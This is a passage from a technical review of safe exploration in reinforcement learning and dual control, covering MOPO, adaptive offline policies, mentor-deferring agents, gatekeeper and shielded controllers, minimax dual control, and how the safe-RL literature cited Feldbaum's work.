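| Walker, medium skill | 17.8 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 81.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 23.7 | 56.0 | 111.9 | 0.8 |

In the last row, MOPO's data included expert behaviour, but it scored less than a quarter of what plain imitation did. The theorem guarantees a result close to the behaviour policy's when the model is accurate where that policy acts, so either the error estimate or the optimisation must have failed.

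MOPO did better where the task required behaviour outside the dataset. In one test, the dataset showed a robot running, and the new reward was for jumping as well. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO averaged 4,017 and MBPO 2,971. A soft penalty lets a policy move beyond the data if the predicted gain is large enough. MOReL, developed at the same time by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, instead ends the simulated run when uncertainty crosses a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that MOPO's approach lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to situations the data covers.

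These results are from 2020, and later assessments are less favourable. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often cannot recover the expert-level performance present in its dataset, even though well-calibrated uncertainty and a well-chosen λ should in theory yield only safe improvements. That agrees with the last row of the table. The 2026 tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues lists ensembles as a way to quantify uncertainty in model-based reinforcement learning, but it attributes the safety of such methods to additions such as barrier functions and safety filters.

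### When there is no data collection to stop

During offline training, the dataset and the uncertainty it leaves stay the same whichever policy the algorithm considers. A penalty therefore cannot start the loop between weak controls and poor data that causes turn-off, though it may still make the policy too cautious.

The loop returns if the designer later retrains the model on records of the deployed policy. In the example above with λ = 1, the controller applies no control, so its records contain no information about b. After retraining, v is still 10, and the penalty again leads the controller to apply no control. The controller has turned off as an online one would, but with weeks between steps instead of seconds.

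A policy trained with MOPO is a fixed rule from states to actions, so unless it is retrained, it does not learn from the results of its actions after deployment. The cautious controller is less rigid because it updates m and v after every step.

### A policy that goes on learning

In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) object to this rigidity. In one of their examples, a driver has plenty of data about a city's main roads and little about a side street that may be faster. A pessimistic policy always takes the main road, while an adaptive one tries the side street and turns back if it is congested.

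In another example, an agent has to leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A picture shows which one, but the agent sometimes misreads it. If the agent follows a fixed policy and picks the wrong door, it stays in the same state and tries the same door for the rest of the episode. Suppose the agent gives the doors probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The fixed policy gets out 40% of the time, however pessimistic it is. A policy that crosses off each door it finds locked gets out within two attempts 70% of the time, and always within four.

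Ghosh and colleagues explain the advantage in Bayesian terms. A limited dataset is compatible with many decision processes, and the agent does not know which one it is in. Maximising the average return over them is a Bayes-adaptive problem, so the best policy depends on the agent's current belief as well as the physical state. They prove that in some such problems the best fixed policy performs far worse than the best adaptive one. Pessimistic methods use the belief only once, to set the penalties.

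The APE-V algorithm keeps a simple version of the belief. It trains several value functions, each representing one hypothesis about the environment, and gives them equal weights at the start of an episode. After each transition, it lowers the weight of any value function whose estimate does not match the observed reward plus that function's estimate for the next state. The policy receives both the state and the weights. During training, APE-V also computes how each recorded transition would shift the weights, so the value of an action includes the effect of learning from it.

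In the simulated room, the agent had to classify small photographs to find the unlocked door. The adaptive policies succeeded more often than the fixed ones. A pessimistic policy did badly when some of the value functions were wrong, because a single low estimate was enough to keep it from the right door. APE-V could often succeed when only one value function was right.

One comparison separates passive from active learning. Training the value functions without regard to adaptation and only reweighting them during the episode raised success considerably, but less than the full method did. The full method tended to try nearby doors first instead of going strictly from the most likely to the least likely, which saved walking. In Bar-Shalom and Tse's terms, the reweighting-only version is a feedback policy and the full method is a closed-loop policy.

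The other experiments gave smaller gains. In one, the agent learned from data on either 200 or 1,000 mazes and then had to solve mazes it had never seen. With 200 training mazes, APE-V solved 31% of the new mazes and the pessimistic version solved 23%. With 1,000, the figures were 79% and 75%, a difference no larger than the reported error of 4 points. On D4RL the improvement was minor, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to datasets that seldom fit several distinct hypotheses.

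APE-V's belief is rough because it weights each hypothesis by the values it predicts. Two environments with different transitions but the same values are therefore indistinguishable, and if every value function is wrong, reweighting them may not help. Still, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a position paper, supports the idea. It argues that when a policy will keep improving through interaction, offline training should preserve its ability to adapt instead of removing uncertainty for immediate robustness.

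### Traps

Adaptation works in these examples because the agent survives its mistakes. An agent that tries a locked door loses a few steps, and the driver can turn round. If the wrong door led to a pit, the agent would discover its mistake too late to adapt.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that such traps are a problem for any strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current situation. This is a weak requirement, because an agent caught in a trap can meet it by doing as well as is possible from inside the trap.

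Even so, the guarantee forces the agent to try everything. Suppose it stopped testing some sequence of actions in a situation that keeps recurring. There is another computable environment that has behaved identically so far but would give the maximum reward forever after one more test. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in, and the guarantee has to hold in both, so it must keep testing. If each test has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 1,000 tests and below 0.005% after 10,000.

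Under the theorem, any event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recurring opportunities to cause it. The theorem assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring.

The theorem is sound, but it has limits when applied to a real robot. It concerns an infinite lifetime and doesn't specify how soon the accident comes. It also depends on a guarantee for every computable environment, whereas SafeOpt assumes that values change gradually, which lets it rule out some possibilities without testing them. The word "incapacitated" in the title also covers harmless cases. For example, if an engineer puts a reliable fence around a crater, the rover can no longer fall in, and this satisfies the theorem even though the rover is intact. Cohen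 and colleagues reply that for an advanced agent in the real world, being unable to destroy itself would mean a huge loss of capacity. That is plausible for a person or an autopilot, but less plausible for a rover that a fence keeps out of a crater.

The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. In one of their examples, the first action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with an even chance that it never changes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayesian agent should test the second action at the start, because one test raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. If a test at step 100 fails, the probability that the reward will never come is 102/103. Another test is then worth at most about 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops exploring for good. It may miss a better reward forever,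 but stopping is the right decision given what it knows, as it was for the controllers that had no reason to learn.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, either a human or an existing safe policy. The more information Mentee expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

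Mentee was tested on a 10 by 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a permanent reward of −30. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred in about 7% of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, one of which used Thompson sampling. Those three had no access to the mentor's knowledge of the traps, so the comparison mainly shows the value of that knowledge. Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts for itself, because it then maximises expected reward.

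Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent cautious at those moments too. Their agent adds up the probabilities of its world models, starting with the most probable, and keeps just enough models for the total to exceed a chosen level β. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across these models. Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and β is 95%. The agent keeps the first three. Suppose also that one plan is worth 0.9 in the first two models and 0 in the third, while another is worth 0.5 in all three. This agent chooses the second plan, whereas an agent that averages over the models would choose the first.

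The agent always defers to the mentor if every plan is worth 0 in at least one of the models it keeps. Otherwise, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, and defers if the mentor's value under that sample exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, a gap of 0.4 leads the agent to defer 20% of the time. The mentor thus supplies data that the agent's pessimism would otherwise stop it from collecting.

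The agent has the same long-run guarantees as Mentee, together with one about safety. Take any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the initial probability of a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then pays nothing forever. If β is high enough, that model stays among those the agent keeps. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The designer does not have to describe the catastrophe, or even think of it.

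The agent can do more than imitate the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs include both the true world and the mentor's true policy, that the observed rewards never fall below some positive number, and that a program with limited resources could detect the event. The mentor must also be trusted not to cause the event. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is intractable except with very simple sets of models, and their performance results hold only in the limit.

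The size of w is a further difficulty. They point out that a long initial period under the mentor could raise the probability of the true world. But this does not change the catastrophic model's probability relative to the true one, because both predict the same observations until the event occurs. If each extra bit of description halves a model's initial probability, an event that takes 50 bits to describe makes the catastrophic model about 10⁻¹⁵ times as probable as the true one. Keeping the bound on failure below 1% would then require β to be within about 10⁻¹⁷ of 1. The designer cannot calculate the required β for a catastrophe nobody has thought of, and an agent with β so close to 1 would consider a vast number of far-fetched models and ask for help for a very long time.

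Cohen and Hutter hope that tractable approximations will preserve these results. The proof works only if, for every possible catastrophe, at least one model predicts it. MOPO's ensemble is an obvious candidate for an approximation, but it may not meet this condition because it contains only a handful of networks trained on the same data. If the data contain no catastrophe, there is no reason to expect any of the networks to predict one, and even the worst case among their predictions may look safe.

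## Adding safety guarantees to dual control

SafeOpt tests only settings it can certify as safe, whereas a classical dual controller probes whenever the information is worth more than the average harm, even if the probe might push the state past a safety limit.

In the unknown-sign problem, the best probe was about 0.25 for a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Half the time, this probe pushes the state from 1 towards 1.25. If the state must stay below 1.2, the probe breaks the limit about 35% of the time. A rule that tolerates a 5% risk would allow a probe of only about 0.07, after which the sign that appears more likely would still be wrong 24% of the time.

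Among later dual controllers for linear systems, Umenberger and Schön's guarantees stability with high probability, and the one in *Robust Dual Control based on Gain Scheduling* (2020) has performance guarantees. But a stable system that performs well on average can still overshoot a limit while the controller is learning.

### A safe plan to return to

*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) presents a method that checks every experiment before the robot carries it out. The robot's unknown parameters, such as air drag, lie within known bounds. Disturbances are also bounded, and the robot measures its state exactly.

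The robot first computes a backup trajectory to its goal, made up of a planned path and a tube around it. A feedback controller keeps the actual state inside the tube for every parameter value and disturbance within the bounds. If the whole tube avoids the obstacles, the robot does too. More uncertainty about the parameters means wider bounds and a wider tube, so the planned path has to stay further from the obstacles.

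Next the robot plans several informative detours, which last 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on. For each detour, the planner balances mission performance against a reward for movements that reveal the parameters, and it requires the detour to end on the backup trajectory. The planner ignores obstacles at this stage. It then computes a tube around each detour and rejects the detour if the tube touches an obstacle or if the feedback might need more control than the robot can apply.

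A detour is also allowed only if the cost so far, its own extra cost and the cost of finishing along the backup add up to less than a limit set by the user. Among the detours that pass both tests, the robot picks the one with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty, after a discount for length. If none passes, it follows the backup. Afterwards it discards all parameter values that are inconsistent with the new measurements, computes a new backup and repeats the process.

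The algorithm has to predict the reduction in uncertainty before it has the data. In the scalar system, suppose the noise is at most 0.1 in magnitude. Under a control u, two gains can produce the same measurement if their difference times |u| is at most 0.2, so every gain consistent with the measurement lies within 0.2/|u| of the true one. For a control of 0.5, that is 0.4 on either side, and the algorithm predicts an interval of width 0.8. This prediction is cautious, because one measurement actually leaves an interval no wider than 0.4. If the gain is already known to lie in an interval of width 2, the algorithm predicts no benefit from a control of 0.2, because the predicted width is also 2, although the measurement would at least halve the interval.

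Naveed and colleagues prove that the robot satisfies its constraints and stays within its budget. The proof assumes that the first backup fits the budget and that better knowledge never makes the backup use more of the budget.

They tested the method on two simulated quadrotors (small helicopters with four rotors). The first had one unknown drag coefficient. A 6-second detour helped cut the coefficient's interval by 88%, and the mission cost was 82.5% of the baseline, which used the backup alone. The second had two unknown coefficients and flew through a narrow corridor, where the safety check rejected many detours. One interval shrank by 89% and the other by only 34%, and the mission cost was 81.3% of the baseline. The budget allowed 110% in both cases. The baseline never updated its bounds, so these results do not separate the benefit of probing from that of learning from ordinary flight.

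### How much the probing added

The 2026 version by Naveed and colleagues makes that comparison. It adds a passive learner, which updates its bounds but never makes a detour, and a planner that always includes a weighted reward for information. The budget now covers only the predicted extra cost of exploring. The table shows how long each method took to finish.

| Task | No learning | Passive learning | Weighted information | Checked detours |
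|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, scenario 1 | 18.68 s | 10.78 s | 13.98 s | 9.96 s |
| Quadrotor, scenario 2 | 16.00 s | 11.76 s | 11.96 s | 11.64 s |
| Quadrotor, scenario 3 | 15.94 s | 11.70 s | 11.92 s | 11.54 s |
| Racing lap | 244.85 s | 77.10 s | 77.90 s | 76.40 s |

The checked detours gave the fastest time in every task, but passive learning alone achieved 91% of the reduction in time in the first scenario and at least 96% in the others. A quadrotor experiences drag whenever it flies to its goal, and a racing car loads its tyres whenever it takes a corner, so most of the information is available without a detour. The results include no measure of spread, and the smallest advantage over passive learning is 0.12 seconds.

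In every task, the weighted planner reduced the uncertainty slightly more than the checked detours did, but was slower. On the racing track, it drove to gather information for 71 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the checked detours. Naveed and colleagues also varied the weight on its reward for information. They list 244.85 seconds for a weight of zero, the same as for no learning. This makes the reward look far more valuable than it was, because a planner without that reward that still updated its friction estimate would be the passive learner, which took 77.10 seconds.

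The method maximizes the reduction in uncertainty within the budget, but it does not calculate whether the parameter matters for the rest of the mission. A fixed exploration bonus has the same weakness, though here the budget limits the damage. Naveed and colleagues leave the link between reduced uncertainty and later cost to future work.

### A 5% risk on a slippery road

The racing car's backup follows the fast racing plan for a while and then drives slowly along the centre of the track. This backup is not safe by construction, so the algorithm tests each plan in 1,000 simulations, with a friction value drawn uniformly from the current interval and random disturbances. It calculates an upper bound on the probability of failure from the number of failures, and accepts the plan if the bound is below a chosen tolerance. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the bound is 0.71%.

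In a separate test, the true friction was 0.45, the lowest value in the car's initial interval. After 0.3 seconds, the interval had shrunk to between 0.45 and 0.58. With a tolerance of 1%, the car drove for eight seconds without a violation. With a tolerance of 5%, it accepted an informative plan that had failed in 22 of the 1,000 simulations, and then exceeded the tyre-force limit. With a tolerance of 10%, it accepted a longer plan with 66 failures and again exceeded the limit.

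Naveed and colleagues say these outcomes are consistent with the failure probabilities they allowed. But those probabilities are averages over the friction interval, and the real road has only one friction value. A plan that failed whenever friction was below 0.453 would fail in about 22 of 1,000 simulations, but it would fail every time on this road. The 5% therefore describes the car's uncertainty and may be a poor estimate of the risk on a particular road.

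The guarantee also covers only one planning step. If a lap contained 100 such steps, a tolerance of 1% at each would guarantee nothing about the whole lap. The quadrotor version is stricter because it requires safety for every parameter value in the interval, wherever in the interval the true value lies.

### Planning for the override

A robot can also have a safety filter, or shield, that monitors it during execution and overrides the planner if a collision is imminent, for instance by braking hard. The planner can then probe without endangering anyone, as long as the shield's assumptions about the surroundings are correct. But emergency stops hurt the robot's performance, and a planner that ignores them will overestimate how well risky actions perform.

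In 2024, Haimin Hu, David Isele, Sangjae Bae and Jaime Fisac published a dual controller that accounts for the shield's overrides when it plans. The controller treats another agent's intention, such as a driver's willingness to give way, as the unknown parameter. It plans over a sampled tree of possible futures in which it updates its belief about that intention, and it penalises any emergency manoeuvre that the shield would trigger. They demonstrated it in simulated driving and on one-tenth-scale cars.

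An example with invented costs shows what this changes. A car is trying to merge in front of another driver, who will give way with 80% probability. The car can wait, merge at once, or edge over slightly to see how the driver reacts.

| Plan | Cost if the driver gives way | Cost if not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Merge at once | 2 | 50, because the shield brakes | 11.6 |
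| Edge over, then decide | 3 | 11 | 4.6 |

Suppose the planner ignores the shield and assumes it could abandon a failed merge at a cost of 10. It then chooses to merge at once, expecting a cost of 3.6, when the true expected cost is 11.6. If the planner accounts for the shield's override, it edges over first, at an expected cost of 4.6. This probe is worthwhile here because it replaces an emergency stop with an early decision to wait. If the stop cost less than 15, merging at once would be the best plan.

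Anticipating the override makes the robot more efficient, but its safety still comes from the shield. The shield depends on an assumed limit on what the other driver might do.

### An adversary that chooses the system

Averages over a belief can hide the one case that matters, as on the slippery road. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, removes the belief and lets an adversary choose both the disturbances and the unknown part of the system. His system is

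x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

where x now has several components, A is a known matrix, u is a single input and B is an unknown vector within known bounds. Starting from x = 0, the controller guarantees that

E Σ [xᵀ S x + R u²] ≤ γ² Σ |w|²

The left side is the expected total cost, with weights S on the state and R on the control. The expectation is over the controller's random choices. The right side is the total squared disturbance times a constant γ², so only large disturbances can cause large costs.

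The controller needs randomness because an adversary could exploit a predictable probe. Suppose the state is 1, there is no noise, and the gain is +1 or −1. If the controller always applies 0.5, the adversary picks the gain that moves the state to 1.5, making the squared state 2.25. If the controller instead applies 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, the expected squared state is 1.25 for either gain. The controller learns just as much about the gain, since the size of the control is the same.

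In Rantzer's example, A has eigenvalues 1.1 and 0.5, so without control one component of the state grows by 10% per step and the other halves. He sets γ = 10, R = 0.01 and S to 0.1 times the identity matrix. His theorem sets a minimum for the root-mean-square control, and this minimum depends on the state. If the state lies entirely in the growing direction, the minimum is 28% of the state's size. If it lies in the shrinking direction, the controller may do nothing. For a mixture, the controller has to act once the growing component is about 1.4 times the shrinking one.

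The simulation starts close to the shrinking direction. The controller stays idle for the first three steps and learns nothing about B. At the fourth step it applies one randomised input and quickly learns B. Once it has enough data, it acts on its best estimate without further randomisation. Unlike the cautious controller, it must act when the state requires action, even if it has little information about B.

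With the weights in the example, the guarantee bounds the total squared state by 1,000 times the total squared disturbance, but it does not keep the state within a limit. A single disturbance of size 1 could be followed by a state of size 30 without violating the bound.

The result is also limited to a narrow class of systems. A must be known and there can be only one input. The system may have at most one direction in which the state fails to shrink fast enough by itself, and the same measure of the state's size must work for every allowed B. Rantzer lists learning A and B together, adding inputs and relaxing the last condition as the next steps. An earlier controller in the same line of work, from *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024), cannot observe the state directly. It acts on one of several candidate models, chosen according to their estimates. This creates another danger,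 because switching between controllers can destabilise a system even when each is stable by itself.

### When any probe makes the worst case worse

For a hard limit, the relevant quantity is the largest deviation that can ever occur. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, calculates it exactly for a scalar system,

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here the gain is known to be 1, but a can be anything between −Δ and Δ. The state starts at zero, and an adversary chooses a and disturbances of size at most 1. The tightest bound any controller can guarantee is |x| ≤ 1 + Δ. If a machine must keep |x| below 3, for instance, someone has to establish that |a| < 2 before the controller starts, because no learning method can replace that knowledge.

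The optimal controller never probes. It tracks the interval of values of a that fit the data and acts as if a were the midpoint. For example, when Δ = 3, the adversary first pushes the state from 0 to 1, which reveals nothing about a because a multiplies zero. The midpoint is still 0, so the controller applies no control. The adversary can then choose a = 3 and a disturbance of 1, which sends the state to 4. Only a = 3 can explain such a large jump, so the jump determines a exactly, and the controller keeps the state within 1 from then on. A smaller jump would leave more uncertainty about a, but that uncertainty would multiply a smaller state.

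Suppose the controller had instead started with a probe of 0.5. The adversary would add its disturbance in the same direction, bringing the state to 1.5 and then to 5.5. The probe increases the damage before the controller can learn anything from it. Ho also shows that if a controller explores for a while and then fixes its feedback, the adversary can drive the state to at least 1 + 2Δ, which is 7 here. If the controller's probes are never larger than the disturbances, the adversary can cancel them, and the state can grow without limit after the feedback is fixed.

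Rantzer's controller has to probe and Ho's does not because the two problems differ in what is unknown. Any deviation of the state reveals something about a, so Ho's controller receives information exactly when it needs it. A controller can learn about the gain b only by acting. If a were 1.1 and the sign of b unknown, a controller that waited for information before acting would let the state grow forever. The criterion also matters. Ho notes that under a total cost, where later reductions can offset the increase caused by a probe, probing can be optimal even when the input carries no penalty and can cancel the dynamics completely.

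The result gives engineers a reason not to add exploration by default. Probing also added little on the racing track, where the car learned most of what it needed just by driving.

### Room for probing in a learned model

Ho and Rantzer know the form of their equations, but Mulagaleti and Bemporad (2026), in *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems*, start with an unknown nonlinear system and a model fitted to data. They use model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead within the constraints, applies the first control of the plan and plans again. Their model has 42 parameters and blends three linear systems in proportions set by a small neural network.

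Optimising tracking and exploration together would be a difficult nonconvex problem, so the method divides the permitted control range between them. If the control may lie between −1 and 1 and the designer reserves 30% for probing, the tracking control gets −0.7 to 0.7 and the probe gets −0.3 to 0.3. The tracking controller treats the probe as an unknown disturbance and plans a tube that contains the model's state for any probe in that range. The algorithm can then choose the most informative of 20 random probe sequences without invalidating the plan. Computation takes an average of 8 milliseconds per step.

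The model's parameters change while the controller runs, and a sudden change could leave the controller without a feasible plan. Mulagaleti and Bemporad therefore let the estimator make only updates that keep the current plan, extended by one step, valid. They prove that the controller always finds a plan and that the model stays stable as long as its parameters change gradually. These guarantees apply to the model and do not ensure that the real system respects its output limits.

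They tested the method on two simulated masses connected by springs and dampers, with a limit on the measured position. The table gives averages over 10 runs of 5,000 steps. Violation is the sum of the squared amounts by which the position exceeded the limit.

| Controller | Tracking cost | Violation | Model error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 390 | 0.15 | 0.198 |
| Learning, no probing | 350 | 1.16 | 0.045 |
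| 10% of the range for probing | 308 | 3.67 | 0.009 |
| 20% | 244 | 0.93 | 0.007 |
| 30% | 204 | 0.18 | 0.006 |

Probing clearly improved tracking, which was best when probing used 30% of the control range. Above 30%, tracking deteriorated because too little control was left for it. With 10%, the controller had three times as many violations as the one that learned without probing, because the probes pushed the system past the limit before the model had become accurate. With 30%, the model improved fast enough for violations to fall again, but no learning controller had fewer violations than the one that never learned. The standard deviation of violations between runs was about as large as their average.

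A designer could tighten the limits inside the planner to allow for the model's errors. Mulagaleti and Bemporad plan to add this, but it requires a bound on those errors. They point out that for models learned from data, such a bound is often unavailable or too conservative to be useful.

### What remains unproved for larger models

These proofs rely on assumptions that are hard to meet when a robot is controlled through a large neural network. The gatekeeper method requires equations that are linear in the unknown parameters, so that each measurement rules out values on one side of a plane and linear programming can find the new bounds. A neural network's output depends on its weights in a far more complicated way, so the set of weights that fit the data is not bounded by planes. The method also requires initial bounds that certainly contain the true parameters, but there may be no setting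 of the weights that describes the real system exactly.

Sampling avoids the linear equations, but it becomes less reliable as the number of parameters grows. Suppose a plan is unsafe only if each of ten parameters lies in the worse half of its interval. Uniform sampling finds this combination on average once in 1,024 draws, so a plan tested in 1,000 simulations would pass the racing car's 1% test about three times in four. If the real system had that combination, the plan would fail every time. Searching directly for the worst combination would be safer, but for a large network nobody can generally guarantee that the search has found it.

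The worst-case theory is no more advanced. Ho leaves open whether his exact result extends beyond one dimension, and expects the higher-dimensional problem to be much harder. Rantzer's theorem allows several state components but only one unknown input vector. Rantzer also cites his review with Tomas Meijer for the 2027 *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*, *Dual control: On exploration-exploitation in linear systems*, which, judging by its title, covers only linear systems.

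A shield or backup can protect a robot whose planner uses a large learned model, provided the protection does not depend on that model. For a car on an empty road, a simple braking controller and a cautious bound on friction may be enough. For a robot that handles unfamiliar objects, the designer may have no simpler model to build the backup from, and would then have to rely on the learned model to check that the robot's experiments are safe.

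## Who cited dual control in the safe exploration literature

Most of the methods in the previous section that combine probing with safety come from control engineers, who present their work as dual control. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long studied the same conflict between learning and avoiding harm, and at least some of them knew of the older theory. The field's standard textbook mentions Feldbaum, and researchers in Bayesian reinforcement learning knew the approximations of the 1970s.

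### The textbook and the thesis

In the historical notes of *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that control engineers describe the conflict between exploration and exploitation as one between identification and control, and that Feldbaum called it the dual control problem. They cite his 1965 book *Optimal Control Systems* instead of the original papers. They also trace temporal-difference learning, which uses each prediction of future reward to correct the one before it, to a 1977 paper by Ian Witten about an adaptive controller. A student who learned the field from this book could have met dual control, but only in passing. Most of the book's algorithms explore more simply, for example by occasionally taking a random action.

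Michael Duff's 2002 thesis is stronger evidence, because its subject is the belief-state equation itself. Klenske and Hennig cite it, along with a 2011 paper by Hennig, to show that Bayesian reinforcement learning researchers were "certainly aware" of the work of Tse, Bar-Shalom and Meier. Duff's 2003 paper *Design for an Optimal Probe* plans over belief states and keeps the older word for them, "hyperstates".

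Klenske and Hennig write that the work of the 1970s "has not found widespread attention". They give no count to support this, and they had a reason to see the method as neglected because they were reviving it. In their own paper, they take the enlarged state from Feldbaum, the cautious rule from Dreyfus and the algorithm from Tse and Bar-Shalom, and refer readers to Wittenmark's 1995 overview for the rest of the older theory.

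### How safety researchers divided up the problem

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), the most influential survey of the field, defines the subject as maximising expected return where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter during learning, deployment or both. It sorts methods into two groups, and dual control does not obviously fit in either. One group changes the optimality criterion, for instance by guarding against the worst case. The other changes how the learner explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk.

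A dual controller does neither, because its caution and its probing both follow from minimising the ordinary expected cost. A researcher who used García and Fernández's classification to look for methods could therefore easily have missed dual control, although this difference in framing does not show what García and Fernández had read.

A year later, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed safe exploration as one of five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example is a cleaning robot that should try different ways of mopping but must never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They note that common exploration methods, which act at random or treat untried actions optimistically, do nothing to avoid such accidents. They also warn that a coherent exploration plan could do more harm than random actions. The warning also applies to a dual controller, because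 it probes according to a plan and its model may leave out the danger.

The paper discusses six remedies.

| Remedy | What the learner does | Closest idea in dual control |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive criteria | penalises variance or guards against very bad outcomes | caution, which needs no change of criterion |
| Demonstrations | starts from an expert's behaviour | a more accurate prior |
| Simulated exploration | makes most of its mistakes in a simulator | a period when probing costs nothing |
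| Bounded exploration | experiments freely where no action can do serious harm | none in Feldbaum's problem |
| Trusted policy oversight | tries only actions from which a trusted policy can recover | none originally, but recent safe dual controllers use backup trajectories |
| Human oversight | checks risky actions with a person | none |

These remedies reduce the harm from trials or the number of trials the learner needs, but none calculates how much a particular trial would improve later decisions. Amodei and colleagues come closest to this in another example, where someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. They observe that it takes very little prior knowledge to tell which is safer.

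A dual controller would compare what each purchase costs with what the information would save later. It would choose the book only if its prior gave the tiger's owner some chance of being mauled. If the prior left this out, the controller might well choose the tiger, because a live animal provides more information. Both approaches depend on someone supplying knowledge of the danger in advance, but a classical dual controller weighs the mauling against the value of the information, while bounded exploration rules it out.

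### Counting accidents during training

In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for measuring progress on safe exploration. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching hazards. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and in the main experiments the robot was supposed to break a constraint on no more than 25 of them on average.

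Ray and colleagues score an agent on its average return, its average cost per episode and its cost rate, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. An agent that meets the cost limit ranks above one that does not. If both meet it, the one with a better return or cost rate ranks higher, provided it is no worse on the other measure.

The cost rate includes accidents during training, which a test of the finished policy would miss. Suppose two agents train for 10 million steps and end with the same return. The first breaks a constraint 50,000 times in the first million steps and never again. The second breaks it 20 times in every episode, or 200,000 times in all. Their cost rates are 0.005 and 0.02 per step, so the first agent ranks higher. The cost rate thus favours agents whose early mistakes prevent more mistakes later, and a dual controller that minimises total cost would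 also accept such early mistakes.

The learning algorithms that Ray and colleagues tested do not estimate how many later accidents a present one might prevent. The Lagrangian algorithms, which stayed within the limit most reliably, raise the penalty on violations when the current policy exceeds the limit and lower it when the policy complies.

The limit is also too high for most real machines, because an agent that stayed exactly at it would break a constraint 250,000 times in 10 million steps. Under the definition that Yang and colleagues use, every interaction must satisfy the constraints, so a single violation during training is a failure.

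SafeOpt and MOPO both extend earlier machine learning methods. SafeOpt adds a safety rule to methods for optimising an unknown function with Gaussian processes, and MOPO adds a penalty to MBPO. MOPO's penalty is also linear in the model's error, while the cautious controller's is quadratic, which suggests that the two penalties arose separately. This is only indirect evidence, because someone who knew about caution could still have preferred a linear penalty.

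### Feldbaum in recent bibliographies

At least one recent paper, *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026), cites Feldbaum's papers alongside SafeOpt, SafeMDP, Moldovan and Abbeel's paper, and García and Fernández's survey. Its reference list dates all four parts of "Dual control theory" to 1960, although the last two appeared in 1961. An author could easily make this mistake by copying the reference from another paper or by shortening the entry after reading all four parts, so the reference list alone cannot show how much the paper draws on Feldbaum's work.

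In *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification*, Mendez, Schena and colleagues (2026) describe Feldbaum's idea of dual control as sacrificing immediate performance for information that improves later decisions. They distinguish it from ordinary exploration because it values information by its effect on future uncertainty and performance. Their method improves a controller together with a digital twin, a simulation that they keep updating with measurements from the real system. Their explanation of dual control is clear, but that doesn't mean the method uses it.

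Some of Mendez and colleagues' trials aim at good performance, and others excite the system to help identify the twin's parameters. A schedule fixed in advance determines which kind comes next, so the method can choose an informative experiment but does not calculate whether any experiment is worthwhile at that moment. Mendez and colleagues suggest that the schedule could instead respond to stagnating performance or growing prediction errors. That would bring the method closer to Feldbaum's problem, but it would still not weigh an experiment's drawbacks against its later benefit.

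Some control engineers also follow reinforcement learning research. Naveed and colleagues discuss algorithms that use optimism to encourage exploration and pessimism to stabilise value estimates. They object that these algorithms build exploration into the learning update, without a separate decision about when to explore. Their own method makes that decision explicitly by checking each detour against a safety requirement and a budget.

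### One paragraph in a long tutorial

The October 2026 tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues suggests that dual control now gets little attention in learning-based control. They review ten years of conference sessions on the subject, which included 182 papers, and cite more than 300 works. Dual control gets one short paragraph and three references, to Feldbaum's first paper and two 2020 papers by Elena Arcari and colleagues. The recurring themes they list include neural networks, Gaussian processes, predictive control and barrier functions, but not dual control.

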